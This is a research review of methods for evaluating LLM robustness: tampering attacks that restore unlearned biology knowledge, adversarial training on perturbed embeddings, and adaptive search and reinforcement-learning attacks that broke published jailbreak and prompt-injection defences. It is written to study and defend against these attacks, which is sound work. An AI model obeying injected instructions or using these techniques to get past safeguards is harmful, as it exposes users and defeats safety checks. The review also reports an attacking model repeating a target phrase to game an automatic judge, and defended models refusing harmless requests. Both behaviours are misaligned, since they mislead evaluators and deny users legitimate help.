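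In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare evaluating a model with embedding attacks to designing a building to carry several times its expected load. They call such attacks model tampering and tested what can be learned from them about text attacks.

### Tampering with 65 models

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could be misused. They saved eight versions from each training run and added one model that another team had released, for a total of 65 models. They then measured how far each attack raised each model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would score about 25%.

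The five text attacks were GCG, *AutoPrompt*, PAIR, a hand-written prompt and BEAST, a beam search that doesn't use gradients. There were six tampering attacks:

- The embedding attack adds a limited perturbation to the embeddings of a fixed instruction in front of each question.
- The latent attack does the same to the activations of one of the network's layers.
- Pruning removes 15% of the weights.
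- Benign fine-tuning trains the model briefly on Wikipedia text.
- LoRA fine-tuning trains small matrices added to the network, using biology papers.
- Full fine-tuning trains all the weights on biology papers.

Each attack had to work for any question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer. The table shows accuracy on the biology test for the original model and the best version from four of the unlearning methods. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of the model's ordinary answers before any attack.

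| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering restored nearly all of the knowledge that circuit breaking was meant to remove, although the removal had looked almost complete under text attacks alone. Only TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, kept accuracy low under every attack, but it also left the model barely able to write fluently.

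Fine-tuning for a single step on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text could hardly have retaught the model that much, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

#### Cautious estimates and accurate predictions

Fine-tuning gave the most conservative estimates. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a text attack without sharing its details with the researchers who had built the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models.

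The milder forms of tampering were better at predicting which models text attacks would break. The embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning all had success rates that correlated with those of the five text attacks. Correlations with the Institute's attack were weaker, and Che and colleagues describe only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning as still clear. The evidence for embedding attacks is therefore weakest for predicting an unfamiliar text attack, which is where a stand-in would be most useful.

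Tampering attacks provided some information that text attacks alone did not. Che and colleagues used the results of a few attacks to predict the worst damage that any text attack would do to a model. With four attacks, including tampering attacks among them improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. Including them didn't consistently improve predictions of the average success of text attacks.

None of these estimates is guaranteed. Che and colleagues' embedding attack could only perturb a fixed instruction within a limit, so it didn't cover every possible text attack. Fine-tuning doesn't include text attacks as a special case either. It gave cautious estimates in these experiments, but the Institute's attack did better on five models, so fine-tuning can also underestimate a text attack.

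The text attacks may also have been too easy to beat. GCG used between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, or 2% to 10% of a standard run, so a longer search might have beaten fine-tuning on more models. The 65 models came from one original model and only a few training runs, so they provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. On a different test of hazardous biology knowledge, the tampering results predicted the models' scores poorly.

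Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the text attacks on all eight, but not on the ninth, which its developer had trained to comply with any request. The success of tampering didn't clearly correlate with that of the five text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule out a correlation. It did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, but tampering usually didn't do more damage than Cascade. An evaluator who treated fine-tuning as the worst case would have underestimated the damage Cascade could do to some models.

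### Is a test that every model fails still useful?

One objection is that an attack with enough freedom will break any model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests, and the most damaging attack on every model scored above 0.74.

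Embedding attacks without a size limit have the same problem. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, ran such an attack on several models, including some they had trained to resist perturbed embeddings. The loss fell to zero on all of them, as we would expect from Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem. If every model fails a test, a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model is safe from text attacks.

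The objection has less force for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can carry out embedding attacks on it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that robustness to continuous attacks had been an unsolved problem for a decade, and raises the question of whether developers can protect open models from embedding attacks at all. If they can't, a test that every open model fails could accurately reflect the risk. Users of a closed model can only send text, so the result matters there only if it provides information about the model's vulnerability to text attacks.

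#### Effort and perturbation size

Even if every model eventually fails, some may take more effort to break. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tampering defences often claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in independent tests the best defences withstood only several hundred. That is still many more than the single step that undid most of the unlearning in Che and colleagues' experiments. Hossain and colleagues also report each model's average score over all the malicious attacks, because a low average suggests an attacker would have to search longer for one that works.

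Effort is a useful measure only if the model still works after the attack. Some attacks made models comply with harmful requests but damaged them so much that their answers might have been useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore excluded any setting that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

An evaluator can also limit the size of the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues allowed only small changes to the embeddings of a request, their specially trained models were more robust than the originals. This test can show differences between models that an unlimited attack would make look equally bad. But a text attack can replace a token with one whose embedding is far away, or rewrite the whole request, so resistance to small embedding changes doesn't establish resistance to text attacks.

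#### Ranking models

Embedding attacks could still be useful stand-ins if they ranked models by robustness in the same order as text attacks do. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 models with fewer than about ten billion parameters. They compared against six text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, which together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They counted the text attacks as successful on a request if any of its prompts worked.

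One study compared three fast substitutes for text attacks: an embedding attack, forcing the model to begin its answer by agreeing, and asking the harmful question directly. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 1,731 seconds for the six text attacks. Its success rate had a linear correlation of 0.87 with theirs, so it gave a reasonable estimate of how often they would succeed.

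Sending plain harmful requests, with no attack, was even better for ranking models. Across different families of models, this method's rank correlation with the text attacks was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two substitutes. Robust models rarely answer plain harmful requests, so the method needs at least 50 of them to tell these models apart, but each takes only about a second. An evaluator who only wants to rank models may therefore not need an embedding attack.

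Beyer and colleagues had to use text attacks as their reference, so their results show that embedding attacks predict what a strong set of text attacks will find, but not how well they predict what a perfect search would find. A developer also can't tell from a correct ranking whether even the best model is safe.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Developers can make the same substitution during training. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a model and trains it to behave well under the attack. In its general form, it is a min-max problem:

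$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta,\, x+\delta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the embeddings of a request, and δᵢ for the change to the embedding of its i-th token. The attacker looks for the changes that raise the training loss the most without moving any embedding further than ε. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed embeddings, and the process repeats with another batch of requests.

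Xhonneux and colleagues used a slightly different version for language models. They search for the change to the embeddings that makes a particular harmful answer most probable. They then train the model to make a refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable for the changed embeddings. Their main method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

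Training on embedding attacks is faster than training on text attacks. R2D2, an earlier method that uses text attacks, runs five steps of GCG for each adversarial example, which takes 2,570 forward and backward passes. CAT uses embedding attacks and takes ten gradient steps, or 20 passes. Over a full training run, R2D2 needed about 166 million passes and CAT needed 234,000.

For most models, ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Changes that small may not correspond to any change in the text. When Liu and colleagues made small changes to embeddings, projection returned the original tokens. So it is surprising that this training helped against text attacks at all. The table shows success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after training.

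| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The perturbations seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a related method but left out the attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 62.5 points when they used a single attack step per example.

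They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could reduce the compute needed for evaluation. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only about four models, all versions of Gemma.

PAIR, which rewrites the whole request in ordinary language, still worked on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral after training. Training also taught some models to refuse harmless requests phrased as blunt commands, the style of most harmful requests in the training data. Phi-3-Mini answered 65% of 40 harmless requests written in that style, down from 97.5% before training.

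### Why would small changes to embeddings protect against text?

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. Its input is a list of N solved regression problems followed by an unsolved one, and it has to predict the missing answer. An attacker can shift the inputs of the last M solved problems by up to ρ each. After adversarial training on embeddings with radius ε, the model's expected error under this attack satisfies:

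$$\text{error} \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε increases the denominator, so training against larger changes to the embeddings lowers the bound on the error from changes to the inputs. If the smallest singular value is 1 and the matrix stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term.

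This is plausible for the simplified model because a small change to its input causes a limited change to the embedding, which training may already have covered. But its inputs are continuous numbers, so the theory leaves out the jumps between tokens that make text attacks difficult. Lowering the upper bound on the error also doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the second term doesn't shrink as ε grows.

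Fu and Wang used the formula to improve CAT by adding a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. On Vicuna, ordinary CAT cut GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6%, but it also cut the share of answers that a judge preferred to an older model's from 77% to 37%. With the penalty, GCG's success rate was 16.4% and the judge preferred 65% of the answers. However, a Llama 3 model trained with the penalty gave worse answers than one trained with ordinary CAT.

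These results weakly support the theory. In the version with the penalty, Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain why Vicuna's answers remained better. Changing the strength of the penalty made little consistent difference.

Training on a limited attack can also protect against a larger one when both use text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result that training on adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones. This suggests developers might not have to train on the longest attacks, but it doesn't cover attacks that reword the request.

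### Where the protection ends

*MixAT* (2025) tested models trained with CAT against a wider range of attacks. On Llama-3-8B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. Across four models trained with CAT, at least one attack succeeded on between 67.5% and 92.5% of requests. Testing only GCG would have made these models look robust.

According to the study, this happens because perturbed embeddings don't correspond to real text. Its own method first rewords a harmful request to make it more persuasive, then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. The training therefore covers small regions around many texts. This reduced the share of requests on which any attack succeeded to between 7.5% and 25%. These figures are rough, with only 40 requests per model.

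Part of the protection came from refusing too much. On 250 harmless requests designed to detect this, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 98%, the CAT version with 48% and the *MixAT* version with 40%.

Even training on reworded requests left a large gap. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe two ways adversarial training can fail. The attack may not find the worst change near a training example, or the training examples may not represent the requests people could write. CAT addresses only the first problem, so a model can resist every small change to a request and still comply when someone rewrites it in the past tense.

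The test used inpainting, an attack that uses a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker fixes the beginning of a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes requests that could have led to it. The table shows the share of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack elicited from versions of Llama-3-8B. LAT is a training method that perturbs the model's internal activations. The last column counts a behaviour as elicited if any of five attacks succeeded.

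| Training method | GCG | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% |
| *MixAT* with GCG examples | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted requests only | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% |

An embedding attack that stays close to the original request tests the kind of robustness that CAT trains, so this model would probably look much safer against such an attack than it did before CAT training. Yet natural-sounding text worked on 88% of the behaviours. A limited embedding attack can therefore make a model look safer than it is, while an unlimited one breaks every model.

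DAT, Hu and colleagues' own method, applies CAT to inpainted requests. For each harmful behaviour in the training set, a diffusion model writes 1,000 requests, and DAT keeps the 16 that work best on the model. Both the inpainted requests and CAT's perturbed embeddings were necessary. Without the perturbed embeddings, training protected well against inpainting, but an attack that tries many random alterations of a request still succeeded 88% of the time. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the share of behaviours that at least one attack could elicit to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT.

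Training on more effective requests also made the model more resistant. Hu and colleagues compared models that complied with harmless requests at matched rates. The model trained on the 16 most effective requests for each behaviour resisted inpainting on 78% of the test behaviours, compared with 39% for the model trained on the 16 least effective. But inpainting supplied both DAT's training examples and the hardest test, though with different sets of behaviours, so DAT may be less effective against natural rewordings that a diffusion model would rarely write.

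## What can be concluded when text attacks on an aligned model fail?

In Hu and colleagues' hardest test, all five attacks on the model trained with DAT failed for 64% of the harmful behaviours. These failures alone don't show whether adversarial text exists for those behaviours. But if someone has measured how often an attack finds solutions that exist, an evaluator can calculate how much its failures should count as evidence that no such text exists.

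### How much one failure should count

Let π be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that an adversarial sequence exists for a particular target. Let d be the probability that the attack finds one if it exists. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a sequence exists even though the attack failed:

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the probability that an adversarial sequence exists and the attack misses it. The extra term in the denominator, 1 − π, is the probability that no such sequence exists.

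ARCA passed 11.1% of the known-solution tests on GPT-2. Suppose an evaluator runs it on 1,000 targets and expects half of them to have a solution. At the same success rate, ARCA would find about 56 of those 500 solutions and miss 444. It would also fail on the 500 targets that have none. So 444 of its 944 failures would be on targets that have a solution, and one failure should lower the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a solution exists only from 50% to 47%. An attack that finds 90% of solutions would miss only 50 of the 500, and a failure would lower the estimate to 9%, as in the SODA example.

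| Share of existing solutions the attack finds | After one failure, starting at 50% | After one failure, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The right-hand column is often more realistic. Attacks with hand-written templates have succeeded on every request in tests of several aligned models, so an evaluator of a similar model has little reason to start at even odds.

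Failures on many different targets are more informative. If an attack that finds 90% of solutions fails on all 100 targets in a benchmark, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of such targets have a solution. For an attack that finds 11.1%, the limit is about 27%.

These figures hold only if the attack finds solutions on the aligned model as often as it did in the test. Even on GPT-2, ARCA missed far more solutions in the known-solution tests than in the chat experiment. Its success rate on Vicuna could therefore be well above or below 11.1%, and nobody has measured it.

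Twenty independent failures by an attack with an 11.1% chance of finding an existing adversarial sequence provide about as much evidence that none exists as one failure by an attack with a 90% chance. But if the attack always misses the same targets, failures after the first add no evidence.

A defence can also lower d without removing any solutions, as k-Winners-Take-All did for images. An evaluator who had measured d on an undefended model would then overestimate how strongly the attack's failures on the defended model suggest that no solutions exist.

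### Defences that earlier attacks had failed to break

Schwinn and colleagues report that later studies, including Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), broke more than 50 defences for image models and similar systems that had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. These studies often adapted standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. For example, if a defence altered the image at random, the attacker averaged the gradient over many random alterations. If a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, the attacker replaced that step with a smooth approximation.

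*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 12 language model defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some target jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output. Others target prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model processes for a user, such as an email.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which propose a text, score the result and use the score to propose a better text. In the search attack, a language model rewrote promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model learned from the scores to write better attacks. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In the human attack, more than 500 people attacked some of the defences in a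 competition with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues ran the fourth attack, GCG, against only one defence.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as an agent that handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The median covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median attempts to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
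|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Separate classifier flags injections | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Separate classifier | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
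| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked against PIGuard or MELON, but the search succeeded in most scenarios against both. Against GPT-5 Mini without any defence, the fixed attack also never worked, while the search reached a 75% success rate. An attacker who adapts can therefore succeed often even where a fixed list of attacks always fails.

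The other five defences did no better. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against StruQ, which uses similar training. It also redirected the model in every case against Data Sentinel, which checks whether untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Data Sentinel's original evaluation had included GCG and reported that the detector missed almost nothing. Against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, reinforcement learning had a success rate of 98% and GCG 96%.

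Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack also reached a 100% success rate against circuit breaking, on requests from HarmBench. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR had all scored 0% on requests from the same collection against one model with this defence. Nasr and colleagues may have attacked a different model, but their result suggests that many of those earlier attacks probably missed adversarial text that existed. Their attack also broke the defence completely with real text, whereas previous evidence for a complete break had come from embeddings.

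These results depend very little on gradients. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based text attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. GCG's 96% success rate against RPO shows that gradient-based attacks can still work against some defences, but an evaluator who used only GCG would probably have judged some of the other defences much stronger than they are.

#### The search missed solutions that people found

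At least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. The human successes prove that solutions existed, so the comparison is an unplanned known-solution test, in which the search missed about nine solutions. If that rate carried over to a new scenario, an evaluator who started with even odds that a successful attack existed would lower the probability to about 24% after one failure of the search. That failure is much better evidence than a failure of ARCA, but it still leaves a substantial chance of a missed attack.

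The comparison favours people in one respect, because many participants attempted each scenario but the search had only a single run. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so restarts would probably have helped. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The search also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. Evaluators sometimes check an attack by giving it more compute to see whether it finds more solutions. That check could have misled them here, because the search had leveled off while people were still finding solutions.

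#### Failures that follow from a system's design

Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defence because they could predict the result. In a plan-then-execute system, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. If the attacker needs the agent to take an action that isn't in the plan, no wording of the text will help. An evaluator can therefore conclude from the design that every such attack will fail, without relying on the quality of the search. But this design suits only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. It also doesn't stop text from corrupting the content of an action already in the plan.

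### Measuring the attack before trusting it

Most of the values of d above came from tests built for another purpose or from comparisons made afterwards. Schwinn and colleagues propose designing research to measure d from the start. A developer could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input, then ask researchers to extract the key. The task is guaranteed to have a solution, success is easy to verify, and nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Companies could release such models with protections resembling those in their products, without disclosing how the protections work.

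This is close to the Trojan Detection Challenge, but an attacker would only have to obtain the key, not recover the planted input. The difficulty would need careful tuning. If the model ignored every input except one exact string of random tokens, the loss might not guide a search until it had found nearly all of the string. Even a very good attack would then fail, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it works on harmful requests, where many different inputs would probably succeed.

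Schwinn and colleagues also suggest simpler targets. A benchmark could test only whether a model uses slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than it can judge harm in general. Researchers could also compare attacks by how much they raise the probability of a fixed benign answer, which requires no judge. These proposals assume that attacks are weak mainly because of their optimisation algorithms, so that progress on a simple target would carry over to complicated ones. *Claudini* gives some support for this assumption, since an attack that an AI agent developed on random strings also worked on a model trained for security.

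Rando and colleagues make a similar recommendation in *Position*. Image researchers mostly studied attacks that could change each pixel only slightly. Resisting these attacks was necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and everyone was measuring the same thing. Researchers could limit attacks on language models in a similar way, such as to a prefix of fixed length or a limited number of edits to a sentence. Rando and colleagues note that a decade of work has not solved even the image version, and argue that if researchers can't make progress on narrow, formal problems, they have little hope of solving the broad ones.

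They also cite automatic judges as a reason to study simpler problems. A defence that filters answers with a classifier similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because it blocks exactly the answers that the judge would count as successful attacks. A judge can also produce false successes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times so that the defended model would echo it. This earned a high score but revealed nothing important about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

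Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection to their proposal, which is that simple problems can draw attention away from real ones. Image defences that withstood tiny pixel changes failed when someone changed the colours or simulated bad weather. People rather than optimisers discovered that many language models comply with harmful requests phrased in the past tense. A benchmark with a hidden key would not have revealed this weakness. That limits what evaluators can learn about a model from such a benchmark, but its purpose would be to measure the attack. If an attack scored high, an evaluator could trust its failures on similar problems but would still need people to look for other kinds of attack.

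Without such measurements, readers may judge a defence by how long it has gone without a published successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues warn that this is weaker evidence for language models than it was for image models. Attacks on language models take so much compute and effort that few independent researchers have the resources or incentive to test other people's defences. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences later the same year, but many of those researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so their study doesn't show that smaller groups can do this routinely.

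### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues. It reports results from both fixed and optimised attacks, which show how much the two can differ.

The fixed collection contains 1,804 prompt injections that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. After 15 attempts per scenario, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 1.0% overall and 0.3% on coding tasks. The optimised attacks came from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. When Anthropic turned on its probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions, Shade still succeeded in 18 scenarios.

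The two tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, so the gap isn't due only to optimisation. Shade also had the advantage of training on the same 40 scenarios. But it trained against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan ran it unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker who trained against Fable 5.1 itself might have done better.

Shade's results also show why 200 failures in one scenario shouldn't count as 200 independent pieces of evidence. Without the probes, 9.26% of all attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in a row would be about four in a billion, yet all 200 attempts failed in nine scenarios. Those scenarios were much harder for Shade than the others, either because they had no solution or because Shade rarely finds the kind of solution they had.

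Another result suggests that Shade misses solutions. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning turned off, Shade succeeded in four scenarios without the probes and in seven with them. Probes that only flag suspicious material should not make a model easier to attack. If these probes didn't, at least seven scenarios were solvable without them, and Shade missed at least three of those, or 43%. The numbers are small, and some solutions may work only occasionally because the model's responses vary. But the low success rates of attacks on Sonnet 5, under 1% of attempts, are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear.

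Even the score on a fixed collection depends on when someone runs the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also begun to test its models with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, but this made little difference to the success rates Anthropic checked.

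The Decoder's headline refers to a different result, in which attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If these were a random sample and the attacker never missed a working attack, one could be 95% confident that at most 2.3% of similar scenarios had one. If the attacker found only 11.1% of working attacks, the limit would be 21%. How the attacker was built therefore matters as much as the number of successful attacks. In the September card's browser test, Anthropic generated the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. If the Opus 5 test worked the same way, its result shows that old attacks no longer work, which is useful but far from a solution to the problem.

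Developers also differ in which attack results they report. In early 2026, VentureBeat described an independent test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. A reader who sees a single low rate should look for the number of attempts, whether the attacker could respond to earlier failures, and which model the attacker trained against.

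### When a higher cost is protection enough

A developer may reply that a practical defence only has to make adversarial text too hard to find, so if searches over tokens are weak, that weakness is a form of protection. Rando and colleagues consider a version of this view, in which companies combine several imperfect safeguards to make failures rare. They accept that this has protected users. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

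Some of Nasr and colleagues' results support this argument. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions tricked Gemini 2.5 Pro (with reasoning on) when it had no defence, and 0.4% did when it used MELON. An attacker would need about 250 submissions per success instead of about nine. A provider that blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests would stop many attackers before they succeeded. Anthropic's probes had a similar but smaller effect, reducing Shade's success rate on Fable 5.1 from about one in 11 attempts to one in 49.

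Other defences added very little protection. The search attack typically needed 14 attempts to break an undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 37 to break Meta SecAlign, which is the same model with extra training. A program can make 37 attempts quickly. Competitors succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, although different people may have attacked the two versions. PIGuard was the most resistant defence in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

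The attacker may also need to find a working attack only once. Anthropic points out that one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that reads it. Nasr and colleagues contrast this kind of difficulty with that of breaking cryptography, which would take more computation than anyone can perform. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours doesn't offer that kind of security. Attacks can also suddenly become easier when someone invents a better method, as happened on some models with the agent-designed attacks in *Claudini*.

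A provider can respond to a better attack by updating a closed model, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can wait for better attacks or tamper with the weights, so the difficulty of attacking the model with text today offers little lasting protection.

Rando and colleagues also accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but they see barely any improvement against the worst possible attack. Claims about typical attacks and claims about the worst case need different evidence. If a developer says that GCG fails on 95% of requests within 256,000 forward passes, the failures support that claim directly, however many solutions GCG missed. The claim that no adversarial text exists for those requests depends on GCG's miss rate, and so does any prediction about how the model will withstand a better search.
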